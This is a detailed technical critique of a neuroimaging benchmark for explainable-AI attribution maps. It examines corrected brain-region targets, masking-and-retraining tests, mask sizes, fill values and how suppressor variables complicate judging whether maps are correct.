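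The correction mostly worked. It raised the share sharply for seven targets, to at least 0.90. The other three results were weaker, with about 40% of the significant voxels outside the mask for the postcentral gyrus, nearly half for the short insular gyrus, and more than half for the brain stem. Siegel and colleagues write that they achieved similar localisation for all ten targets, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

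The size of the masks is also unclear. The main text of the companion manuscript gives a dilation of 20 mm for this calculation, but the appendix describes outlines dilated by 2 mm. The figures for the pallidum suggest the larger value. One pallidum takes up about 2 cubic centimetres, and a 2 mm border would bring it to perhaps 5. If that mask held 15% of all significant voxels before correction, the significant voxels would fill at most about 33 cubic centimetres, or roughly 3% of the brain. That does not fit the raw correlation map, which shows correlations across the whole brain. With a 20 mm border, the mask would be around 100 cubic centimetres and the significant voxels could fill more than 600, which fits the map much better.

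If the larger value is right, a share of 1.00 means that every significant voxel lay within two centimetres of the pallidum. This area also contains the putamen and parts of the thalamus and the lateral ventricle. A share of 1.00 would still rule out strong correlations with distant parts of the brain, but not with these neighbouring structures.

The test also misses weak correlations. With 5,000 people and so many voxels, a correlation must reach roughly 0.07 to be significant. A voxel just below this threshold explains less than half a percent of the target's variance, but a network trained on more than 36,000 scans may be able to combine many such voxels to predict the target. The network can also use patterns that no single voxel shows, such as the shape of a boundary.

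Finally, the shares are not independent evidence, because the researchers chose k by looking at the same kind of map and stopping where the correlations looked local. Only blanking out the region and training a new network can show whether the information is confined to it.

### Component counts that do not add up

Four of the component counts in the table are impossible under the procedure that Siegel and colleagues describe. A set of 99 measures yields at most 99 components, and fewer once the target region's measures are removed. But the table lists 120 for the putamen, 125 for the caudate, 145 for the hippocampus and 175 for the pallidum.

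The text of the same manuscript differs from the table, giving a range of 20 to 75 components for the subcortical intensities and 15 to 55 for the volumes. The caption to the pallidum's correlation maps describes precise localisation at 15 components. The text and the table agree on the cortical targets.

The table may come from a run with a larger set of measures. Combining the subcortical and cortical sets would give 543 measures, which would make all the listed counts possible. The subcortical targets would then also be corrected for differences in the cortex, so they would differ somewhat from those described. But this is a guess, and the counts could also be mistakes.

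The paper's submission history lists only one version, which Siegel and colleagues posted on 4 August 2025, so it does not resolve the matter. The code would show which measures they used, but the paper has placeholders where the links to the code and data should be. The follow-up project at the University of Tübingen plans to release benchmarks and open tools, which may eventually let researchers recompute the targets.

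The discrepancy matters most to anyone who wants to reproduce the targets. It matters less for comparing explanation methods, because the researchers run the masking test on the finished target, and the test works the same way however many components they removed. If a network cannot predict the target without the region, the target is usable even if the record of how they built it is wrong.

It does weaken one of their conclusions, however. Siegel and colleagues take the higher counts for cortical measures as a sign that global influences affect the cortex more strongly. But the cortical set is more than four times as large as the subcortical one, so its variation is spread over more components to begin with. The counts also differ greatly between similar targets. The researchers used 425 components for the gyrus rectus but 145 for the area of the nearby orbital gyrus. Removing the gyrus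 rectus's own six measures leaves 438, so 425 components is 97% of the maximum. The correction is then almost the same as a regression on every other cortical measure, and reducing them to components achieves very little.

### Targets that combine two regions

Many diseases affect several parts of the brain. Alzheimer's disease, for example, may shrink both the hippocampus and the frontal lobes. To imitate this, Siegel and colleagues combined corrected targets into two "artificial diseases", each involving one cortical and one subcortical region. In the first, patients have a large gyrus rectus and a small caudate. In the second, they have a thick postcentral gyrus and a small hippocampus.

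"Large" or "thick" here means above the 60th percentile of the corrected target, and "small" means at or below the 40th. The researchers dropped everyone who fell between the two percentiles on either target, to make the groups easier to separate. Any remaining people who did not meet both criteria became controls.

These rules determine the group sizes. Dropping the middle fifth on each of two unrelated targets leaves 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of people. Patients must be in the top 40% on one target and the bottom 40% on the other, so they make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the original cohort and 16/64 = 25% of those who remain. The actual shares are close to this, with 7,407 patients among 29,246 people (25.3%) for the first disease and 7,258 among 29,268 (24.8%) for the second.

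A network that always answered "control" would therefore be right about 75% of the time. The trained networks reached 83% for the first disease and 80% for the second, which Siegel and colleagues call high performance. They point out that the networks beat the 75% baseline and identified some patients correctly, so the networks had clearly learned something. But the margins are only eight and five percentage points. A network could reach 83% by recognising a third of the patients and calling everyone else a control, or 80% by recognising a fifth, so accuracy alone does not show how well the networks recognised the combination.

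There is a more serious problem with the answer key. Siegel and colleagues merged the masks of both regions and treated the result as the correct answer for everyone. But people fall into four groups of about equal size, and the two regions do not matter equally in all of them. For the first disease, the groups are:

| Gyrus rectus | Caudate | Label | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Patient | Both regions together |
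| Large | Large | Control | The caudate |
| Small | Small | Control | The gyrus rectus |
| Small | Large | Control | Either region is enough |

A person with a large caudate cannot be a patient, whatever the size of the gyrus rectus. If the gyrus rectus is also large, its size is misleading evidence that the person is a patient. A single region decides the label in two of the three control groups, and these two groups make up half of the people in the test.

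A short calculation shows how much this could affect a network. Suppose that the network judges from the scan that the gyrus rectus is large with probability p and that the caudate is small with probability q, and that these are independent. The probability that the person is a patient is then pq. Networks of this kind compute the log-odds of the answer, ln[pq / (1 − pq)], before they convert it into a probability. A small change in the evidence about each region, measured as a change in the log-odds of p or q, alters this output in proportion to

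gyrus rectus: (1 − p) / (1 − pq)  caudate: (1 − q) / (1 − pq)

For a clear patient, with p = q = 0.9, both values are 0.53, so the two regions matter equally. For a control with a large gyrus rectus and a large caudate, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the values are 0.11 for the gyrus rectus and 0.99 for the caudate, so the output is nine times as sensitive to the caudate. A faithful gradient-based map should therefore concentrate on the caudate in this person.

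A real network may instead add up evidence from the two regions. It would then respond to both in everybody and might still be fairly accurate. Nobody knows in advance which strategy a network has learned, so the joint mask does not specify how a correct map should divide its score between the two regions.

The scoring does not reveal this, because Siegel and colleagues measured the share of a map's total score that fell anywhere inside the joint mask. A map that highlights only the caudate gets full marks, which may be right for some controls but is wrong for patients. So does a map that highlights only the gyrus rectus, even for a control whose label depends on the caudate. The artificial diseases were built to test whether a method finds both regions when both matter, but this scoring can only show whether it avoids the rest of the brain.

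The researchers could improve the test without training new networks by scoring the two regions separately and comparing the four groups. In patients, a good map should highlight both regions. In controls with one deciding region, the researchers could check whether the score moves towards that region.

Siegel and colleagues also propose either/or targets, in which any one of several regions can cause the condition and the cause differs from person to person. For example, a disease might affect everyone who has either a small caudate or a small hippocampus. A correct map would highlight the caudate in some patients and the hippocampus in others. This would test whether a method explains individual predictions or only shows which regions the network uses in general. If a method produced the same map of both regions for every patient, the group average could look convincing, but a doctor couldn't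 use the map to find out what is wrong with one person. Patients who met both criteria would have to be left out of the scoring or handled separately, since either region would be enough to explain their label.

The existing artificial diseases contain a target of this kind. Someone is a control for the first disease if their gyrus rectus is small or their caudate is large. Controls who meet only one of these conditions have a label that depends on one region, so they could serve as a first version of the proposed test.

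## Masking the region to check that the information is there

Correlation maps can miss weak signals, so Siegel and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They blanked out the target region in every scan and trained new networks to predict the target from the rest of the brain. If only the target region contains information about the target, these networks should do no better than predicting the mean for everyone.

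### The procedure

For a target such as the corrected volume of the left hippocampus, the test has four steps:

1. Take the region from the atlas and grow it outwards by a fixed distance, so that the mask includes the border.
2. Set every voxel inside the mask to zero in all the scans, and leave the other voxels alone.
3. Train a new network on the blanked scans, with the same settings as before.
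4. Compute R² on blanked scans from people outside the training set, and compare it with the R² of a network that had whole scans.

Masking changes the scan but not the person's target value, which still comes from the intact scan. The network therefore has to predict the size of a hippocampus that is missing from its input. Siegel and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on about 36,600 scans and tested it on about 4,600.

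### The ten results

| Target | R², whole scan | R², region blanked | Share of R² that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity (right) | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Putamen intensity (left) | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Hippocampus volume (left) | 0.72 | 0.04 | 6% |
| Caudate volume (left) | 0.88 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Lateral ventricle volume (left) | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Brain stem volume | 0.77 | 0.31 | 40% |
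| Postcentral gyrus thickness (right) | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus thickness (left) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Gyrus rectus area (left) | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Orbital gyrus area (left) | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0% |

Siegel and colleagues set no threshold for passing, but seven of the targets clearly pass. The hippocampus and the caudate come close. The R² that remains for them after masking is small but probably not noise in the test set. An R² of 0.04 requires a correlation of at least 0.2 between predictions and true values, and with 4,600 people chance rarely produces a correlation above 0.03. The rest of the brain therefore contains a little information about these two targets. It is far too little to explain an R² of 0.72 or 0.88, so a network with that accuracy must be using information from inside the masked region.

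The brain stem fails this check because a network that never received it still explained 31% of the variance in its corrected volume. A map that highlights other parts of the brain could therefore accurately show what the network uses. In their supplement, Siegel and colleagues call the brain stem and the ventricles "minor exceptions" and attribute the remaining predictability to their extensive connections and large, defined shape. That description understates the 40% and does not fit the ventricle's 0.00.

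A simpler explanation is that Siegel and colleagues removed too few components for the brain stem. They removed 15, the fewest for any target, and more than half of the significantly correlated voxels lay outside the mask. The obvious remedy is to remove more components and repeat the test, but they kept the brain stem in their benchmark, in a group of high-contrast targets with the lateral ventricle. Scores for that group are therefore harder to interpret than those for the other targets.

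### Why they trained new networks

A researcher could instead take a network already trained on whole scans, blank out the hippocampus in the test scans and measure how much worse the predictions become. This takes minutes instead of two days per network. However, no scan in the training set had a blanked-out region, so the predictions might get worse because the test scans differ from the training scans rather than because they lack information.

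Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on the damaged photographs, those networks reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

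Hooker and colleagues used this result to build remove-and-retrain, a method for comparing explanation methods. The tester computes an attribution map for every image, replaces each image's highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. They trained five networks for each condition and also removed pixels at random for comparison.

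A small artificial dataset of theirs shows that the two kinds of test answer different questions. Each example had 16 features, which they generated as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is positive. The weights a are zero for all but four features, so only those four contain information about the label. The term η is noise that the features share in different amounts, given by d, and ε is a small amount of independent noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then removed the twelve uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model it held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

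They treat the early fall as a false alarm, which is correct if the tester wants to know where the information is. But the twelve features are useful to the existing model. They contain the shared noise without the signal, so the model can use them to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Blanking them out disrupts the subtraction. A retrained model can cancel the noise another way, using the four informative features alone. Blanking at test time therefore measures what an existing model relies on, mixed with the effect of unfamiliar input, while retraining measures what information a model can still extract from the data.

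Siegel and colleagues needed the second kind of measurement because they wanted to establish a fact about the scans before judging any explanation. Two common objections to remove-and-retrain are much weaker when it is used for this purpose.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall if the data contain a second copy of the removed information. A good map can then look bad. The masking test, however, is meant to detect a second copy. If the ventricles contained a usable copy of the information about the hippocampus, R² should stay high after masking, and the target should fail the test.

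*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) raises the other objection. Its example is an image of two pixels, each on or off at random, with a label that copies the first pixel. A rule that always ranks the first pixel highest gets the best possible score, because removing that pixel destroys all the information about the label. Yet the rule is the same for every network, so it cannot explain how any particular one works. The paper reports a similar effect in photographs, where blurring attribution maps improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the score to rank maps, but the masking test uses no map, only a region that the tester chose in advance.

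Once the masking test has shown where the information is, blanking the region at test time, which takes less computation, could still show how much the network under examination depends on it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) warn in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out pixels can bias such checks. They recommend transformers, a type of network that can handle missing parts of an image more naturally than convolutional networks.

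### When the hole gives away the answer

Retraining also has a weakness, because a network can learn from the shape and position of the hole as well as from the remaining image. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If the tester blanks out the object each time, a new network can find the answer from the position of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks trained only on the masks from one explanation method reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on the full photographs.

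They describe the leak with mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reveals about b and is zero if the two are unrelated. Let y be the quantity to predict, M the mask and x′ the blanked image. Then

I(x′; y) = I(y; x′ | M) + I(y; M) − I(y; M | x′)

The left side is all the information about y that a new network can find in the blanked image. The first term on the right is the information from the remaining image content, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The harder the mask is to reconstruct from the blanked image, the more the third term offsets the second. A constant fill value makes the masked region obvious, so the third term is close to zero and does little to offset the information that leaks through the mask.

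If a researcher takes a region from an atlas and blanks out the same coordinates in every registered scan, the mask is the same for everyone and contains no information about any individual. Both terms that involve the leak are then exactly zero, and the whole result comes from the remaining image content.

Fitting the mask to each person brings the leak back. A mask that follows the outline of someone's hippocampus has roughly the same volume as that hippocampus, so a network could predict the volume from the size of the hole. Siegel and colleagues do fit masks to individuals when they score attribution maps, which is harmless because no network trains on those masks. For the masking test, they describe only atlas masks and mention no individual fitting. The results also suggest that these masks were not fitted, since fitted masks should have left the volumes of the hippocampus, caudate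 and ventricle easy to predict.

A leak of this kind adds information to the blanked scans and raises R², so it can make a good target fail the check but cannot make a bad one pass.

However, these scans contain another mask specific to each person. UK Biobank's software removes the skull by cutting around the brain, which leaves a sharp outline. Tinauer and Langkammer (2025), who trained networks to distinguish 990 scans of Alzheimer's patients from 990 scans of healthy people, point to the contours that skull removal creates as an extra cue. Siegel and colleagues' networks had access to these outlines whether or not the target region was present. The outlines evidently did not help with the seven targets that had an R² of 0.00. They may have contributed to the brain stem's R² of 0.31, but nobody has tested this.

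### What to put in the hole

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) explains that blanking out part of an image removes content, introduces a new colour and adds a shape. Using the same mask for every image controls for the shape, but the fill value still has to be chosen.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) compares three options for masking pixels. Replacing them with the dataset's average value is simple, but it hardly changes pixels that were already close to the average. Random values destroy the content more thoroughly but add fine-grained noise that natural images do not have. Blurring avoids this noise but may leave some of the information.

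Blurring would be the worst choice for the masking test, because the targets for the pallidum and the putamen are average intensities, and blurring a region leaves its average intensity much the same. Setting every voxel in the region to the same constant in every scan removes all of the region's original content, even if some voxels were already close to that value.

Siegel and colleagues filled the masked region with zeros, but they do not say whether they did this before or after rescaling the brightness values, which subtracts 232.55 and divides by 414.41. If they masked first, the region ended up at −0.56, the same value as the empty space around the head. If they rescaled first, it ended up at 0, the average brightness. The order should make little difference to a retrained network, because the masked region is identical in every scan and the network can learn to ignore it.

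The choice of fill could matter a great deal for an existing network. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) therefore fills masked regions with pixels from elsewhere in the same ultrasound image instead of black. Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and add a little random noise. The result is hard to distinguish from the original pixels, and it largely removes the need to retrain when ranking explanation methods. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.15 with a constant fill and 0.84 with the estimated pixels. The version without retraining took less than 1% of the computing time that retraining needed. *What Pixels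 Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same filling method to avoid both creating unfamiliar images and leaking information through the mask.

Filling in the masked region from the tissue around it would avoid the two days of retraining per network, but this method suits scattered pixels better than large holes. Estimating a whole hippocampus this way would produce a smooth patch that doesn't look like a real brain. A test without retraining would still measure what one network uses, so it could not replace a check on the target itself.

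### Two millimetres or twenty

The size of the mask determines how precisely the test locates the information. The companion manuscript gives a border of 20 mm in the methods section and 2 mm in the appendix, and it is just as inconsistent for the correlation maps.

This may look like a slip of little consequence, but volume grows with the cube of the radius. Take a spherical region of 4 cubic centimetres, about the volume of a hippocampus. Its radius r is 9.8 mm, and after dilation by a distance d its volume is

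V = (4/3)π(r + d)³

| Dilation | Radius of the hole | Volume of the hole | Share of the hole that is the region itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 9.8 mm | 4 cm³ | 100% |
| 2 mm | 11.8 mm | 7 cm³ | 57% |
| 5 mm | 14.8 mm | 14 cm³ | 29% |
| 10 mm | 19.8 mm | 33 cm³ | 12% |
| 20 mm | 29.8 mm | 111 cm³ | 4% |

A real hippocampus is long and curved, so it would grow even more than the sphere.

If R² falls to zero with a 2 mm border, the information about the target lies in the region or right beside it, so a map that highlights tissue a centimetre away is hard to defend. If R² reaches zero only with a 20 mm border, the information could be anywhere in a volume 28 times the size of the region. For the hippocampus, that volume includes the temporal horn of the ventricle, one of the proxies that the correction was meant to eliminate, so a test that masks both cannot show that the correction worked.

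Two pieces of evidence favour the larger value. The first is the supplement's definition of a false positive, a highlight in a place unrelated to the target. Siegel and colleagues count a highlight as a false positive only if it lies more than 2 cm from the target region. They justify this distance with their earlier finding that scans contain effectively no information about the target beyond it, which seems to describe a masking test with a 20 mm border.

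The other is the result for the lateral ventricle. Ventricles vary widely in size, and the scans were only roughly aligned to the template. With a fixed mask and a 2 mm border, the fluid in large ventricles would often extend past the edge of the hole, and a network could use the visible part to estimate the volume. An R² of 0.00 would therefore be surprising with a 2 mm border but not with a 20 mm one. The supplement's remark that the ventricles remained somewhat predictable would fit a smaller mask, so there may have been two runs with different borders, though Siegel and colleagues do not mention a second run.

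Blanking out more of a scan can only remove information, so a pass with a 2 mm border would imply a pass with a 20 mm border, and the definition of false positives is safe whichever border the masking test used. The reverse does not hold, which matters for relevance mass accuracy, the main score for attribution maps, because it uses masks with a 2 mm border. If the masking test used 20 mm, a map could score lower for highlighting tissue 1 cm from the target even though a network might legitimately get information there. Until the researchers clarify the mask size, it is safest to assume that the test locates the information to within 2 cm.

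### Controls for the masking test

Blanking out a region and retraining gives one number per target. Several other networks would make that number easier to interpret.

The most important control is a network trained on scans with an equally large hole somewhere else. If R² falls from 0.74 to 0.00 when the putamen is missing but stays near 0.74 when the hole is elsewhere, the drop is due to the location of the hole and not to the damage to the scan. The control hole should also have the same shape, because shape can affect accuracy. When Song and colleagues blanked out 30% of each picture in a set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 73% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered but only 44% if they formed one rectangle. A mirror image of the mask in the other hemisphere would be a natural choice for most targets. It would not work for structures near the midline if the border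 is 20 mm. For example, if the target is the left caudate, the mirrored hole around the right caudate could reach it.

Repeating the test with several mask sizes would show how precisely the information is located. The tester could blank out the region plus a border of 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 mm and report the smallest border at which R² reaches zero. With ten targets, this would require training 50 networks and take about 100 days of processor time, which is a lot but feasible for a group that has already trained dozens of such networks.

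A model given only the target region, with the rest of the image blanked out, would show whether the region alone is enough to predict the target. The masking test cannot show this, because other parts of the brain may help a network interpret the region even if they cannot predict the target on their own.

Repeated training with different random starting weights matters because a network whose training fails also gets an R² of zero. The residual scores for the hippocampus and caudate are somewhat reassuring because they show that networks could pick up fairly weak signals from blanked scans. The result for the postcentral gyrus is less reassuring because the network trained without the region explained none of the variance, even though about 40% of the voxels that correlated significantly with this target lay outside its mask. Each of those correlations may be tiny, and the two analyses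 may have used different masks, but the network may also have missed information that was there.

As a further control, the tester could train a network on the same blanked scans to predict the raw measure instead of the corrected one. Raw hippocampal volume has many proxies in the rest of the scan, so R² should stay well above zero. A high score for the raw volume and a score near zero for the corrected volume would show that networks can learn from the blanked scans and that the correction removed the information they would otherwise have used.

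Siegel and colleagues report none of these controls for the masking test. They give one result per target, with one mask size that they describe inconsistently, and they mention repeated training only for their brain-age networks. For nine of the ten targets, the large drops in R² still make it very unlikely that the predictions rely on distant proxies. The missing controls matter more for claims about the immediate surroundings of each region, because the published results cannot separate the target from its neighbours.

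## Why the rest of the brain can matter even when it predicts nothing alone

The masking test showed that networks could predict nine of the ten targets poorly or not at all without the target region. Siegel and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They write that any attribution outside the target region "can be confidently interpreted as a failure" of the explanation method. Their argument has four steps:

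1. A region-masked model cannot predict the target.
2. So the rest of the brain contains no information about the target.
3. So a network that sees the whole scan does not use the rest of the brain to predict the target.
4. So a map that highlights the rest of the brain is wrong.

The masking results support the first two statements for most targets, if "no information" means none that a network can use without the region. But the third statement does not follow. A feature that predicts nothing on its own can still improve a prediction by helping the network interpret another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it lets a model suppress unwanted variation.

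Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an everyday example. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. In their simplified model,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten (g) + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for everyone else. A reading of 129 is typical of a healthy person who ate 110 g of carbohydrates, but also of a diabetic who ate 10 g. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes in this model, so knowing only what the patient ate is no help. Yet the doctor needs to know it to make sense of the reading.

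### A worked example

The same thing can happen in a brain scan. Let s be the local signal, meaning whatever is peculiar to the target region, with a variance of 1. Let g be global variation that affects the whole brain, such as overall size, with a variance of 3. Both are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other. To keep things simple, suppose that each part of the scan supplies a single number:

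region = s + g  rest of the brain = g  target = s

A network given only the rest of the brain cannot predict the target, because g is unrelated to s. Its R² is 0, so the target passes the masking test.

A network that sees only the region does a little better. Someone with s = 1 and g = −1 has a regional value of 0, but so does someone with s = −1 and g = 1, and the network cannot distinguish them. Only a quarter of the region's variance comes from s, so the best prediction is a quarter of the regional value:

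prediction = [Cov(s, s + g) / Var(s + g)] × region = ¼ × region

R² = Cov(s, s + g)² / [Var(s) × Var(s + g)] = 1 / (1 × 4) = 0.25

A network that sees both can subtract one from the other:

region − rest = (s + g) − g = s

The network has an R² of 1, and it gives the target region a weight of +1 and the rest of the brain a weight of −1. These weights are also the gradients, so a map of their absolute values puts half its total outside the target region. The map accurately shows the network's calculation, but half of it would count as error under Siegel and colleagues' rule.

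The rest of the brain carries no information about the target on its own (I(target; rest) = 0), but it adds information once the region is known (I(target; rest | region) > 0). The masking test measures the first quantity, while a network given the whole scan can also use the second.

The two weights need not be equal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a general version in which the unwanted variation can be stronger in one feature than in the other. If the rest of the brain contained only g/2, for example, the network would need a weight of −2 to cancel g, and two thirds of the map would lie outside the region. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the version with weights of 1 and −1 to show that the two features look equally important even though one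 of them contains no signal.

### The correction creates the need for context

This structure follows from the way Siegel and colleagues build their targets. To reproduce a corrected target from a scan, a network may have to imitate the correction: measure the region, estimate the global variation from elsewhere, and subtract. The worked example shows how the correction changes what each part of the scan can predict:

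| What the network sees | R² for the raw measure (s + g) | R² for the corrected target (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Region only | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Rest of the brain only | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before the correction, the network can predict the target from the region alone, and it can also predict most of it from proxies elsewhere in the brain. After the correction, the network needs both the region and the proxies, because the correction has turned the proxies into suppressors, which improve the prediction when combined with the region even if they predict nothing alone.

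A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much this matters for a real target. The regression makes the corrected target c uncorrelated with the part it subtracts from the raw measure y, so Cov(c, y) = Var(c). If a network knew y exactly and nothing else, a linear prediction of c would therefore have

R² = Var(c)² / [Var(c) × Var(y)] = Var(c) / Var(y)

This is the share of the raw variance that remains after the correction. The network for the corrected caudate reached an R² of 0.88. Raw caudate volume alone could be enough for that only if the regression removed no more than 12% of its variance. For the hippocampus, with an R² of 0.72, the limit is 28%. The standard deviations missing from the companion manuscript would show whether the regression removed more. If it did, the networks must have used other information, either from the rest of the brain or from features of the region besides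 its volume.

Siegel and colleagues concede in their supplement that a network must judge the target region relative to the global effects that the correction removed, and that this is a plausible reason for maps to highlight other areas. They count this need for comparison as an advantage because real applications require similar comparisons. For instance, a doctor has to judge a region's volume against the general shrinkage that comes with age. In the main paper's discussion, they also say that highlighting suppressors is not a failure of explanation methods as such, which contradicts their claim in the same discussion that any attribution outside the target is a failure.

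Their defence is that suppressors are "a rather technical insight" into a model's behaviour, and that explanations in medicine should prioritise regions directly related to the target. This is a reasonable view of what explanations are for, but an accurate map of the model's behaviour is still accurate when it highlights suppressors.

### Two standards for a correct map

The view has a formal version, which Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call the statistical association property. A method has this property if

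the method marks feature xⱼ as important ⇒ xⱼ and the target y are statistically dependent

This is a minimum requirement. A method that meets it can still miss important features, but it never highlights one unrelated to the target.

The main argument for the requirement is that people already read maps this way. If a map marks a brain region as important for predicting a disease, neurologists will discuss the region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. Wilming and colleagues (2021) describe a disease that is equally common in men and women, but whose biological marker has a different normal level in each sex. A good model needs the patient's sex to subtract the right normal level. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

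By this standard, Siegel and colleagues' test is sound for the targets that pass the masking test. Networks could not predict these targets from the brain outside the mask, so a map that highlights distant regions would mislead a neurologist, even if the network uses those regions.

However, few of the methods they compare could be expected to meet the standard. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores that various methods give to a suppressor in a problem with two features. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP all gave it credit, and so does LRP, which reduces to the gradient in a linear model. A method called Pattern did not. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the brain example the output is s, so the scores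 are

region: Cov(s + g, s) = 1  rest of the brain: Cov(g, s) = 0

That analysis did not include SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad would return the weights +1 and −1. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the scan changes nothing. SmoothGrad, the method Siegel and colleagues recommend, would therefore fail their own rule in the worked example. Pattern would pass, but its original form works only for linear models.

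The rival standard is that a map should highlight whatever the network uses. Haufe and colleagues quote a well-known axiom of this kind by Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed Integrated Gradients. Under this axiom, if two inputs differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero score. In the brain example, raising the value for the rest of the brain by 1 while keeping the region's value fixed lowers the prediction by 1, which is one standard deviation of the target. The rest of the brain must therefore receive a non-zero score under the axiom, but the association property requires that score to be zero, so no method can satisfy both.

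Anyone auditing a network has good reason to prefer the second standard. If a hospital installed new software that changed how scans look outside the target region, the network's predictions would go wrong, and a map confined to that region would not have shown this risk. Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different explanations. A developer may want a list of every feature the model uses so that they can remove the others. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex needs to know whether the model uses it as evidence or to cancel a bias in another feature.

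They also point out that "using a feature" is ambiguous. In the brain example, the network's output is always s, so it is statistically independent of g. If a person's brain were larger overall, the region and the rest would both change, but the prediction would stay the same. Only an artificial change to one part of the scan affects the output. So the network uses the rest of the brain in its calculation to make the prediction independent of global variation.

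Siegel and colleagues can legitimately use the association standard, which suits neuroscientists who want to learn about the brain. Under that standard, a low score means that a map could mislead someone about anatomy, but not necessarily that it misrepresents the network. Misrepresentation of the network was the original worry when LRP and SmoothGrad produced opposite explanations of the same brain-age model.

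Martin and Haufe look for a way between the two standards. In the diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features, make a large breakfast look like protection against diabetes. This happens because a large breakfast offers another explanation for a high glucose reading. Their alternative imagines setting the other features by intervention instead of merely observing them:

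ordinary contribution: E[Y | Xⱼ, S] − E[Y | S]

their version: E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here S is the set of other features under consideration, and do(S) means fixing their values from outside. If someone sets the glucose value by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets no credit. Glucose is still informative when someone sets the breakfast by hand, so it gets credit for what it reveals once the breakfast is known. In the brain example, if global variation is treated as a cause of the regional value, the method would give all the credit to the region while still taking account of the context. But the method needs a diagram of which features cause which, and nobody has one for the voxels of a brain scan.

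### Suppressors in non-linear tasks

The examples so far are linear, but the networks used on brain scans are non-linear. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested whether suppressors also mislead explanation methods in non-linear tasks. They generated small images of T and L shapes on a noisy background. In one task, a network had to identify the shape, which could appear anywhere in the image and in any of four rotations.

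The background was either white noise, in which every pixel is independent, or smoothed noise, in which nearby pixels are similar. Smoothing turns the background pixels next to a shape into suppressors. They contain no information about the class, but they resemble the noise on top of the shape, so a network can use them to remove some of that noise. The researchers then measured how much of each map's total fell on the shapes.

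Most methods did worse on smoothed noise, as the researchers had predicted. The smoothing may not explain the whole difference, because they also adjusted the strength of the shapes for each background so that the networks could learn the task. In the task where the shapes moved around, they made up 57.5% of the mixture on white noise but only 37.5% on smoothed noise, and fainter shapes may also be harder for explanation methods to find. In another task, the strength was 10% on both backgrounds, and a simple edge filter outperformed nearly all the explanation methods on smoothed noise.

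That task also exposes a weakness in the association standard. Every image contained both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depended on whether the two matched in brightness. A single pixel of the T is bright half the time in either class, so it is statistically unrelated to the class. Taken literally, the standard would not allow a map to highlight any pixel in the image. *XAI-TRIS* avoids this by also accepting features that are associated with the target "by construction". Martin and Haufe likewise argue that judging features one at a time is not enough, because interactions can create information that no single feature contains.

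The masking test has the same limitation. Suppose a target depended on whether two brain regions were both large or both small, rather than one large and one small. Blanking out either region would reduce R² to zero, so each would pass the test as the only source of information, although the target depends equally on both. The corrected targets are not built this way, but the example shows that an R² of zero doesn't show whether what remains only provides context or is half of the signal.

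Suppressors can also arise in tests with inserted lesions. Oliveira and colleagues blended lesions into brain slices and warn that a network could use the pixels around a lesion to remove the underlying tissue's effect on how the lesion looks. Their score still counts only the lesion pixels as correct.

### What SmoothGrad's maps suggest

Siegel and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's maps concentrated on the target regions and rarely had strong scores more than 2 cm from them. If the networks had depended heavily on the rest of the brain, a gradient-based method should have shown it, as in the worked example. One explanation is that the networks needed little context.

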